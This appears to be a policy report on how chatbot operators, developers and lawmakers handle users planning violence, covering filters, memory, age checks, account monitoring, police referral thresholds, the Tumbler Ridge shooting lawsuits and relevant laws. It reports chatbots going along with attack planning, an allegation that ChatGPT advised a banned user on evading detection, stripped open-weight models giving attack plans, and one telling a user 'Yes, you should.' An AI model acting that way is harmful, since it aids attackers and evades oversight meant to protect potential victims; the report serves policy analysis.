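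An operator could forbid violent characters altogether, but this would rule out most crime, war and fantasy fiction. A narrower rule would let a villain threaten an invented king but make the model drop the character when a user brings in a real person, a real address or a purchase. That rule would have applied in the cases involving the insurance executive and the party headquarters. It would still interrupt some honest writers, especially those who set their stories in real cities.

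### Web search and memory

Web search can help a chatbot find details such as a shop's opening hours or a building's layout when what the model learned in training is out of date or too general for a particular plan. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave help in all of its *Killer Apps* responses. Search may not be the reason, because Perplexity's models and instructions also differed from those of its rivals. But much of what *Killer Apps* counted as help was local information that search can provide.

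The operator could block searches for weapon sellers and particular buildings once a user has expressed a wish to hurt someone. This wouldn't affect a cook looking for a knife, whereas switching search off entirely would make the chatbot useless for many ordinary tasks. An angry person with no real intention of violence would lose a few searches, but this matters little because they could easily use an ordinary search engine. A determined attacker could do the same, so the block wouldn't stop them.

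Such a rule depends on the chatbot taking earlier messages into account, as Claude did in one of its refusals in *Killer Apps*. According to Gizmodo, when asked where to buy knives in Dublin, which would have seemed an ordinary question on its own, Claude declined because of "the clear pattern of your questions", which had moved from revenge on bullies to school stabbings and a map of a school.

Memory of past conversations could let a chatbot connect a question about a building in June with a threat made in March. This matters because mass shooters often plan for months, and someone who starts a new conversation for each question would otherwise look harmless every time. All four products in the McGill audit now keep some memory of past chats, and most have it on by default.

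But memory can also make a chatbot more dangerous. Steel and colleagues warn that a system that remembers a vulnerable teenager for weeks can deepen the teenager's dependence and tailor harmful content to them. A companion that remembers a user's grievances can keep bringing them up. Neither test measured this, because both used short conversations and McGill's accounts had no earlier history.

Memory of past conversations also changes which users a chatbot refuses by mistake. A man who wrote something furious about his manager after a bad day might find months later that the chatbot won't help him plan the office party. If the operator deletes such records after a few weeks, fewer people will be wrongly refused, but the chatbot will also lose most of the record of a plan developed over a long period.

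### Age checks

None of the four products in the audit verifies a user's age at sign-up. ChatGPT estimates age from signals such as the times of day someone is active, and applies stricter settings if the user seems to be under 18 or the estimate is uncertain. Adults who get these settings by mistake can restore full access with a selfie or identity document. Meta also estimates age. Anthropic requires users to be adults but asks for proof only when it sees signs that they may not be. Google lets parents turn on Gemini for younger children, with extra filters. My AI is part of Snapchat, which relies on users to state their own age. EU regulators consider this insufficient, according to Foo (2026), in *Snapchat hit with EU probe into alleged failure to prevent child grooming*.

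An age check reduces help with violence only if the chatbot then follows stricter rules for teenagers. The *Killer Apps* testers posed as 13-year-olds, and most of the products helped them anyway. Age checks also would not affect adults, such as the attackers in Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge.

None of the companies publishes how often its age estimates are wrong. Even a fairly accurate system would restrict many adults. Suppose 10% of users are under 18, and the system identifies 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. Out of every 1,000 users, it would restrict 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of those under the stricter settings would be adults. These adults could get full access back by proving their age, but some would not want to share a passport with a chatbot company.

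### The cost of wrongly refused requests

Steel and colleagues did not count harmless requests that the chatbots refused. They argue that competition largely prevents excessive refusals, because a product that refuses too much loses users to one that doesn't, but that no similar pressure pushes companies towards safety. The second claim is convincing, because the people an attacker hurts are rarely the chatbot company's customers.

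Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and an unhelpful chatbot does not make people leave those apps. A user who needs support may also give up seeking it. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, found that Meta AI took part in planning dangerous activities with teenagers and dismissed legitimate requests for support. A badly designed product can be both unsafe and unhelpful, although operators often describe safety and helpfulness as a trade-off.

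Even a very good filter can mistakenly refuse many conversations, because so few users are planning an attack. Anthropic reported in a paper that its Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Suppose a filter for violence raised refusals by the same amount and caught 90% of real plans, and that one conversation in a million involved a real plan. It would refuse about 4,200 harmless conversations for every plan it caught.

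That might be acceptable if a refusal meant a polite request for more context, or an answer that left out one detail. It is much harder to defend if the user loses their account for a day. So operators can justify sensitive filters only if the first response to a suspicious message is mild, with harsher measures for users who go on to describe a target or a date. The first response could also be more useful. In the McGill audit, only about one in ten conversations about violence or extremism produced an offer of outside help, usually a suicide line with the wording adapted.

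Operators can measure how many honest users each safeguard turns away by pairing each dangerous test conversation with a harmless one that looks similar, such as a hunter asking about rifles or a teacher planning a school evacuation. McGill's whole audit cost about $42 in fees to outside AI services, so adding harmless conversations would be cheap.

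## Watching accounts, banning users and telling the police

Account monitoring focuses on the user rather than the individual requests that filters and refusals handle. If ChatGPT refuses to help a man plan to kill his manager, he can close the window and go on planning. Nobody who could stop him will know unless the company looks at his account and tells someone.

### From an automatic flag to a call to the police

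OpenAI has described its process in the most detail. It says its automatic flagging uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file with known forbidden ones. Hash-matching can find a copy of a well-known manifesto but not a newly written plan.

A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation has to decide whether the user broke the rules and whether the user might hurt someone. A novelist who keeps pushing for realistic detail may break the rules but be harmless. The reviewer can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer study or act against the account.

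The mildest penalty is a warning. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic added warnings to the measures listed in its usage policy from 12 November 2026, alongside limiting, suspending and closing accounts. A warning suits someone who made a stupid joke, but a real plotter who receives one learns that the company has noticed.

Both companies let banned users appeal. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number of appeals. These figures cover all violations, not just those involving violence. Such a low rate could mean that nearly all the bans were right or that the appeals got little attention, and only someone outside the company checking a sample could determine which.

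After banning a user, OpenAI tries to close their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. This is difficult for a service that asks new users for little proof of identity. If the user returns undetected, the ban has made things worse in one respect, because the company no longer knows to watch them. Leaving the original account open under close watch would avoid that, but the company would then be knowingly serving someone who may be planning a murder.

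OpenAI staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk, and may notify the police. Most bans for violence don't lead to such an investigation, and OpenAI tells no one but the user. OpenAI can also alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, and in April 2026 it announced a similar feature for adults, who could name a trusted contact. Both features are meant for users in distress, so they might miss someone who is calmly planning violence.

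### What the companies say they will report

OpenAI's published threshold for telling the police is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A case can meet it even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a date.

Anthropic's position is less specific. Its privacy policy has allowed it to share information with the police proactively since 8 July 2026, according to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions. The policy leaves open when Anthropic would do so. Anthropic does publish counts of its child-safety reports, which came to 14,825 in the first half of 2026. Comparable accounts of how Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI handle threats of violence in their chatbots are hard to find.

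Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) cites 2023 Chinese measures that require providers to promptly stop any misuse they detect and inform the authorities. OpenAI, by contrast, has argued in court that it had no duty to warn anyone before the shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

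The "imminent" threshold, which was decisive in the Tumbler Ridge case, is poorly suited to planned attacks. Mass shooters often plan for months, so a company that waits until an attack is close won't alert the police during most of the planning. The threshold still has a good reason behind it, because an emergency is the clearest justification for breaching someone's privacy.

### Tumbler Ridge before the attack

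The 18-year-old shooter in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, had been discussing mass violence with ChatGPT for more than a year before the attack, according to an amended complaint filed on 8 December 2026. The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot repeatedly went along with her fantasies and gave her advice. They also allege that she had told it she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, which would have given the police a lead.

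OpenAI admits that its automated system flagged her account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. In a letter to Canadian ministers, O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

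The plaintiffs give a different account of that decision. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team, which includes specialists in threat assessment and counterterrorism, urged the company to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The complaint says the company rejected this advice twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). British Columbia alleges in its own lawsuit that chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders overruled the staff. The province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

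The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI had a motive for not calling the police, because it would have had to hand over chat logs that damaged the company. They say its leaders were "unwilling to call the police on their own product". OpenAI denies that Altman was involved and that it acted to protect its valuation, its image or a stock market listing. Neither denial contradicts the claim that staff recommended a referral. If staff did recommend one, people trained to judge such cases looked at the same account and disagreed about it, and the failure would have been more one of judgement than of detection.

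OpenAI also admits that the shooter then used a second account, which its system for recognising banned users missed. The plaintiffs allege that she told ChatGPT why her earlier account had been closed, that it advised her on avoiding detection, and that she went on discussing mass murder with it for months. If they are right, OpenAI could have recognised her as a returning user from what she wrote, without matching the two accounts by technical means. Software that already scans conversations could look for users who say they lost an account over violent content.

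On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13, and finally herself. She also wounded 27 people.

At least one person may have known about the attack beforehand. ABC News reports that US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy. They say she chatted with the shooter for months, gave advice, and agreed to livestream the attack and not to call the police. If they are right, the shooter's leakage gave no warning because she had promised to keep quiet.

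### The apology, the new threshold and the lawsuits

OpenAI found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and gave it to the police. Canadian ministers met the company on 24 February. In a letter two days later, O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of how sensitive the automated flags are.

She also wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI has kept the words "imminent and credible" but now requires less evidence before applying them. An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense, so the practical threshold is now lower than the published wording suggests.

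O'Leary, writing 16 days after the attack, dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so it probably began before the attack. OpenAI could then have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, but she does not mention any such review. It would have involved far fewer accounts than the daily flow of new flags, and it seems an obvious step for any company that lowers its threshold.

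In a letter dated 23 April, Altman wrote, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Newton, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian community*). A local newspaper published the letter, and a spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was genuine. Apologising for not calling the police does not amount to admitting that the law required a call, and OpenAI has fought the lawsuits.

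Victims' families filed the first seven cases in California. Staff and students at the school filed thirty more in early September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argued that any case belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province still sued in San Francisco on 21 September. It wants money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

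The two sides then disputed whether the public could read the chats. OpenAI asked the court to keep them sealed, citing the police investigation, the province's privacy law and a US statute that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against the company. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the US statute applied to ChatGPT. She allowed redactions of guidance on weapons and explosives.

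Three days later OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had declined more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and had urged her to seek professional help in more than 500 messages. It also said that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any of the plaintiffs.

These figures both help and hurt OpenAI's case. They suggest that ChatGPT was not simply compliant, although some refusals may have been for prompts about other things, such as the sexual fantasies the judge mentions. The lack of any mention of the school supports the claim that OpenAI could not have known the target. But 1,800 refusals is very unusual for one user, and a company that counts refusals by account could find her without reading any chats. The number of refusals from the second account would show whether OpenAI had a fair chance to notice her again.

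The amended complaint appeared on 8 December, and the court will hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027. No court has yet tested the allegations. Even if they are all true, it is uncertain whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, since officers might have visited, found a teenager who denied everything, and left.

### Why most referrals would be wrong

In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to call the police about this user without knowing what she would do. Other users looked like her at the time and never hurt anyone. OpenAI has not published how many, but an example with invented figures shows how large the number could be.

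Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack. An automatic detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, and refer those users to the police. The share of referrals that are right is

true referrals / (true referrals + false referrals) = (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 999,999,000 × 0.001 × 0.01)

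which is about 7.5%.

| Stage | Planning an attack | Everyone else | Share planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| After the automatic flag | 900 | About 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| After human review | 810 | About 10,000 | 7.5% |

Both stages are very accurate by ordinary standards, yet more than nine in ten referrals concern someone who is not planning anything. As with filters that wrongly refuse requests, this is because plotters are so rare.

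A large company can easily pay for this review. At ten minutes a case, a million flags would take about 100 full-time reviewers. But reviewers may make mistakes in more than the assumed 1% of cases, because the detector sends them only people who look like plotters, and those cases are the hardest to judge.

Whether 7.5% is too low depends on what the police do with a referral. A country with 2% of the users would receive about 216 referrals a year, or four a week, and about 16 of the 216 would be real. A chance to stop 16 attacks would easily justify four quiet inquiries a week, but armed raids at that rate, nearly all on innocent people, would not be acceptable for long.

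If the company lowers its threshold after a tragedy, so that reviewers keep 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, they would refer 45 more plotters and about 40,000 more innocent people, or roughly 890 for each extra plotter. The share of correct referrals would fall to 1.7%, and officers may stop taking referrals seriously when about 98 in 100 lead to nothing.

More evidence about each user would help more than a lower threshold. One useful piece of evidence is whether a user returns after a ban. Suppose the company bans the 810 plotters and 10,000 others instead of referring them to the police at once. Half of the plotters open a new account and resume planning violence, but only 5% of the others resume anything similar. If the company refers only those who return, it refers 405 plotters and 500 other people, so about 45% of the people it refers are plotters. This rule misses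 half of the plotters, so it could not be the only ground for a referral. It also depends on recognising people who come back, which OpenAI failed to do in the Tumbler Ridge case.

### Whether to refer earlier

The best argument for earlier referral is that planning takes time. Police or a threat-assessment team who hear of a plan months ahead can talk to the person, involve the family and find out whether there are guns in the house. If they hear on the morning of the attack, they can do little except try to get there in time. A chatbot company may also be the only one that both knows of the plan and would report it, if the planner's friends have noticed nothing or approve.

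Privacy is the most common objection. After OpenAI disclosed that it reports some users, Futurism collected angry reactions. Charles McGuinness, an AI developer, recalled Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance and thought it reasonable to suspect that ChatGPT forwards "interesting" content to the government. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about lawyers who use AI to sort through case evidence. Altman had called for conversations with ChatGPT to be as private as those with a therapist, a lawyer or a doctor.

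The comparison with therapy supports less secrecy than it seems to. When a patient seriously threatens someone, therapists in many places may break confidence, and in some places they must. But they don't use software to scan everything a million patients say in search of the one who is dangerous. Critics can accept the therapist's exception for serious threats and still object to the scanning.

In *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, a commentary on Corley's ruling, the Canadian lawyer Lee (2026) points out that chats are company records, which courts can demand and the company can choose to disclose. A defender of monitoring could argue from this that the conversations were never confidential. This is true, but it describes the lack of protection without justifying it. How often chats are read also matters, because a detector reads everybody's all the time, while a court reads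 a few people's after something has gone wrong.

Wrongful police contact is a more concrete harm. The people most likely to set off a false alarm include those with intrusive violent thoughts, people in a mental health crisis, and crime writers. A police visit can be dangerous for someone who is frightened and unwell. A company with users all over the world would also sometimes be reporting them to a government that treats a joke about a minister as a threat. Limiting reports to an "imminent and credible risk" gives users little protection if the local police jail people for much less.

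Some users may stop confiding in chatbots. A man ashamed of his fantasies about killing his manager might tell only a chatbot, and a good chatbot would urge him to get help. If he expects a visit from the police, he may keep quiet, and then he gets no such advice and the company gets no warning. It is unclear how many people would react like this. OpenAI could estimate it by checking its records for a drop in messages about violent thoughts after the news of its referrals spread.

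Others will move to a service that promises not to monitor them. The user in the Islamic State chat room who recommended local chatbots did so to avoid monitoring. The most calculating users are the most likely to leave, so monitoring is better suited to catching impulsive or careless plotters than organised ones.

On balance, the case for referring users to the police earlier is strong only for a small group, including people who state a violent intention and have a weapon or victim in mind, and those who return to the subject after a ban. The case is weak for the much larger number who have only said something alarming. A company can instead ask them what is going on, offer local help, restrict what the chatbot will discuss, or notify a parent. It can also keep the record for longer, so that whoever reviews a second alarm knows about the first.

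When a referral is justified but violence doesn't seem imminent, it would be better to contact a team that includes mental health workers than an emergency line. The direct contacts OpenAI promised Canada could serve this purpose if the people receiving the referrals have the right training.

Companies cannot improve this process much unless they learn what became of their referrals. A reviewer who never hears back from the police cannot know whether the person was dangerous. OpenAI promised the Canadian government transparency about its reporting. The useful figures would be how many users were flagged, banned and referred for violence, how many of the referred users the police judged to be a real threat, and how many attackers were later found to have had an account that nobody referred. Outsiders could then replace the invented numbers above with real ones.

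### What a private computer takes away

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the messages never reach a company, so no company can flag them, ban the user or refer the user to the police. Lowering the threshold for police referrals, which the public may want after an attack, would make no difference in these cases.

If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a private copy, nobody at a company would have worried about her in June 2025. The attack could still have happened, since OpenAI did not call the police beforehand. But OpenAI had the chance to call, and could change its rules afterwards. Much less would also have come out later. The police might have found the conversations on her computer, if she had kept them, but no company could have handed over logs or apologised, and no staff could have said that they had wanted to call the police.

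## What the law requires of developers, operators and hosts

When OpenAI decided in June 2025 not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, it applied its own threshold. Governments are now setting rules, but most of them bind either the company that runs a chatbot or the company that trained a very large model. A man who plans his manager's murder on his own laptop, using a small model with its safeguards removed, deals with neither kind of company.

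| Law | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Open weights | Relevance to violent planning | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Bill C-34 | Operators of public chatbots | Number of users, or designation by the cabinet | Covered only when someone offers them as an online chatbot | Direct, with no minimum number of victims | Before a House of Commons committee |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Release in the EU; more duties above 10^25 training operations | Exempt from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk | Indirect | In force |
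| UK Online Safety Act | Providers of certain online services | Type of service | Covered only as part of such a service | Direct, if an answer is illegal content | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 10^26 training operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | No exemption | Almost none for ordinary weapons | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Revenue above $500 million | Similar to California | Similar to California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
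| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies; developers take part voluntarily | Advanced cyber capability | No separate rule | None | In force |

### Operators in Canada

Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026) is the proposal most directly relevant to violent planning. The government had reportedly considered leaving chatbots out and regulating them later, according to Steel and colleagues, but the bill includes duties specific to chatbots. It covers AI systems that communicate over the internet, are open to the public in Canada, converse in a human-like way, can simulate a lasting relationship, and give answers that aren't fully scripted. This definition includes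 ChatGPT but not a model running offline on a laptop.

The duties apply once a chatbot has a certain number of users, which later regulations will set. The cabinet can also designate a smaller chatbot that poses a significant risk to people in Canada, so a lightly moderated chatbot with few users could still be covered.

Operators would have to take adequate measures to stop a chatbot from giving users harmful content or encouraging acts that could kill or seriously injure someone. If a user expressed an intention to commit such an act, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. These duties would apply regardless of the weapon or the number of victims, so a threat to stab one manager would be covered.

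The bill is weaker against practical help that doesn't encourage violence. Its definition of harmful content covers incitement to violence only if the content actively encourages or threatens an attack. It also covers instructions and training for terrorism, but terrorism must have a political, religious or ideological purpose. Suppose the man asks about the entrances to his old office without explaining why. A factual answer doesn't encourage him, his grudge is personal, and he has expressed no intention to hurt anyone, so arguably none of the duties applies. If he says he wants his manager dead, the chatbot must interrupt and offer him help, but the bill doesn't expressly forbid it from answering his next question. The government could close this gap through regulations that add to the list of harmful behaviour.

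Operators would not have to call the police, but a new Digital Safety Commission would publish guidelines on when they should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The threshold would be "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The harm need not be imminent, so many more cases would qualify than under OpenAI's published threshold. Most of the extra referrals would be false alarms, so the Commission will have to choose its examples carefully.

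The bill also states that operators need not search proactively for harmful content, so the kind of account monitoring that flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter would remain voluntary.

Each operator would have to file a digital safety plan that gives the number of times it notified the police and its criteria, "if any", for doing so. The public version would leave out the circumstances of each notification. Outsiders would have a count of notifications, which they lack now, but would not learn how many of the people reported were dangerous.

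Penalties could reach 3% of global revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater, according to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler. For offences such as defying a Commission order, the maximum is 5% or $20 million. An operator that shows it took due care has a defence.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association objects that platforms keen to avoid fines could suppress controversial but lawful expression, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026). This worry is stronger for chatbots than for social media. The bill doesn't require social media companies to fight harmful content with measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression", but the matching section on chatbots has no such sentence. An operator could be fined for one terrible answer but would face no penalty for turning away thousands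 of crime writers. The Commission must consider freedom of expression when it writes its rules, which helps a little, but adding the same sentence to the chatbot section would be a simple improvement.

The Safe Social Media Act can still be amended. The heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). On 1 December the minister, Marc Miller, said he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) predicts that the committee will turn to amendments in the new year, after one more day of testimony, and notes that the government has the majority to decide which ones pass. Most of the debate has been about banning under-16s from social media and the definition of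 hatred, so the provisions on violent users may pass with little scrutiny.

### Operators in the United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act, already in force, regulates types of online service, and chatbots are not a separate type. *AI chatbots and online regulation*, guidance from the UK regulator Ofcom, explains that the Act covers a chatbot that is a regulated service or part of one. Regulated services include those where users share content with each other, search services, and sites that publish pornography. Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* gives two examples of the first type: services where several people can talk to a chatbot together, and services where users create chatbots for others to use.

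If someone builds a character modelled on a school shooter and shares it, the Act treats what the character writes as user content. But a chatbot that talks to one person at a time and doesn't search the web may fall outside the Act, even when it gives the same answer. In February 2026, the government said it wanted to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content.

Where the Act does apply, it covers ordinary violence fairly well. Illegal content includes terrorist material, threats to kill and the unlawful sale of guns and knives, and the Act sets no minimum number of victims. But a chatbot's answer is illegal content only if it amounts to an offence, and a map of an office does not.

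Both laws apply to services that people use. Steel and colleagues argue that this is right because the model is only one component of a product, and users encounter the whole product. Their audit supports this argument for hosted chatbots, since Meta AI's filter made a large difference regardless of what the underlying model would have said. But this approach leaves out someone who downloads a model and runs it himself, because he uses no product that a regulator could inspect. A law can reach him only by binding someone earlier in the supply chain.

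### Developers of large models

The EU AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

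The Act's open-source exemption spares small open models some paperwork. It is a smaller gap in the safety rules than people sometimes suggest, because small closed models don't have to pass a safety test either.

The duties on large models cover violent planning only if it counts as a systemic risk. Under the Act's definition, such a risk must have a significant impact, for instance on public safety, that can spread at scale. One stabbing would not qualify, although a model that helped thousands of would-be attackers might. The code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names four risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Heath (2026) points out in *Closing the Gap* that terrorism is not a separate category. Developers who follow the code must also consider other risks to public safety,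 so a developer concerned about violent planning could add it to the list, but nothing specifically requires this.

California's SB 53 is more precise, and its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes help with ordinary weapons. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing this risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

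The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people and wounded 27, which is below the law's casualty threshold. A shooting or conventional bombing with 100 victims would exceed the threshold but still wouldn't count, because guns and conventional bombs are not among the listed weapons and the killer would be a person. The law also excludes help based on information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, which would cover much of what attackers have asked chatbots.

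New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws aimed at the same large developers. New York will require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor checking a company against its catastrophic-risk framework would have little reason to examine how its chatbot responds to someone planning a knife attack.

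SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and making a model available for others to modify counts as deploying it. A large developer that publishes weights therefore has to describe how it assessed the risks. But the law does not give the state the power to forbid the release or to require testing of a version with its safeguards removed.

The bigger limitation for violence is the size of the models covered. A common estimate of the calculations used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

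6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^23

This amount of training compute is about one-fourteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than one-hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, which is 10^26 operations. The stripped copy of this model scored about 3 out of 100 on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, and it runs on a home computer. The thresholds therefore leave out the models that a lone attacker could run.

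### Federal policy in the United States

No federal law requires developers to test whether a model will help with violence before they publish it. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that President Biden had ordered. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence on marginal risk and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

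President Trump's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 favoured openness more strongly. It let developers decide whether to publish weights and promised them a supportive environment. It also called for the government to evaluate the most capable systems for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 narrowed the focus again. It directed agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release by 1 August, and to set up a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities". Whether a model is a "covered frontier model" depends on those capabilities, so a model could be very effective at helping with a mass shooting and still fall below the threshold. The testing agreements between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the large developers cover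 cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Starting with hacking makes sense because models have become very good at it and hacking ability is easier to score than the quality of advice on an attack. But the 2024 report's plan was to monitor the evidence and respond, and hardly anyone in the federal government has been monitoring the evidence on ordinary violence. The main exception is GAO's audit, which tested only hosted chatbots.

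The government has shown that it can act quickly against a hosted model. In June 2026, Heath notes, it temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but there is no public case of such controls being imposed on a model because terrorists might use it. Such controls work only if the developer can still withdraw the model.

### What members of Congress saw

At a closed-door demonstration on 22 April 2026, researchers from NCITE, the counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, showed House members how an ordinary model and a stripped one had responded when asked to plan an attack on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary in Washington. The ordinary model refused and the stripped one gave step-by-step instructions, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), which reprints a Politico article.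 Some members also tried stripped models themselves. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

The researchers returned on 1 September for an all-day event with seven laptop stations. One congressional staffer got a plan for a terrorist attack from a chatbot and then asked it, "Should I do this?" It replied, "Yes, you should," according to NCITE (2026).

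That reply was probably the most useful thing anyone saw, because encouragement influences a wavering person even if the plan is poor. The other demonstrations proved less than the reactions suggest. Nobody seems to have compared the answers with a web search or had experts check them, and three seconds is a normal response time for a chatbot, whether or not the answer is right. Members of Congress also publish a good deal about where they will be. NCITE's claim that local models leave messages "untraceable by anyone" is also too strong, because police who seize a computer may find traces on it.

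NCITE's account of the September event mentions no bill, and no law on stripped models has resulted. The closest proposal, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, was already in Congress before the demonstrations. Heath describes it as requiring the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress an assessment of terrorists' use of AI every year for six years. It would place no duties on developers or hosts. The assessments would still be useful, particularly if they recorded which models plotters used and where those models ran.

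### The prosecutors' letters

On 3 December 2026, 21 state and local prosecutors wrote to AI companies through their organisation, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) names ten recipients, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and Character.AI. The prosecutors asked for meetings and five safeguards. They wanted chatbots to withhold information that facilitates gun violence, such as how to buy a gun without a background check, and to switch to a crisis protocol when a user combines an interest in firearms with violent or suicidal intent. They wanted people to review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams. They also wanted companies to publish their firearms policies in one place and keep auditing them.

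The letters have no legal force, but their requests address the known attacks more closely than anything in the state laws on catastrophic risk. The most interesting request is the crisis protocol, which the user could not undo by reframing the conversation or calling it role play. This addresses the finding that models comply much more often when a user gives an innocent reason. The protocol would also restrict a novelist who mentioned a murder clumsily, so a company would need some way to lift it, perhaps through the same human reviewers.

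The letters would change only hosted chatbots, even if every company agreed to everything in them. None of the ten named recipients is a model repository, and a company can't review conversations or start a crisis protocol when its model runs on someone else's computer.

Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general is pushing for legislation that would require heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes. Such a law would add to the pressure from civil suits against OpenAI and give companies another reason to prefer models that refuse too much.

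### Terrorism as its own category in tests

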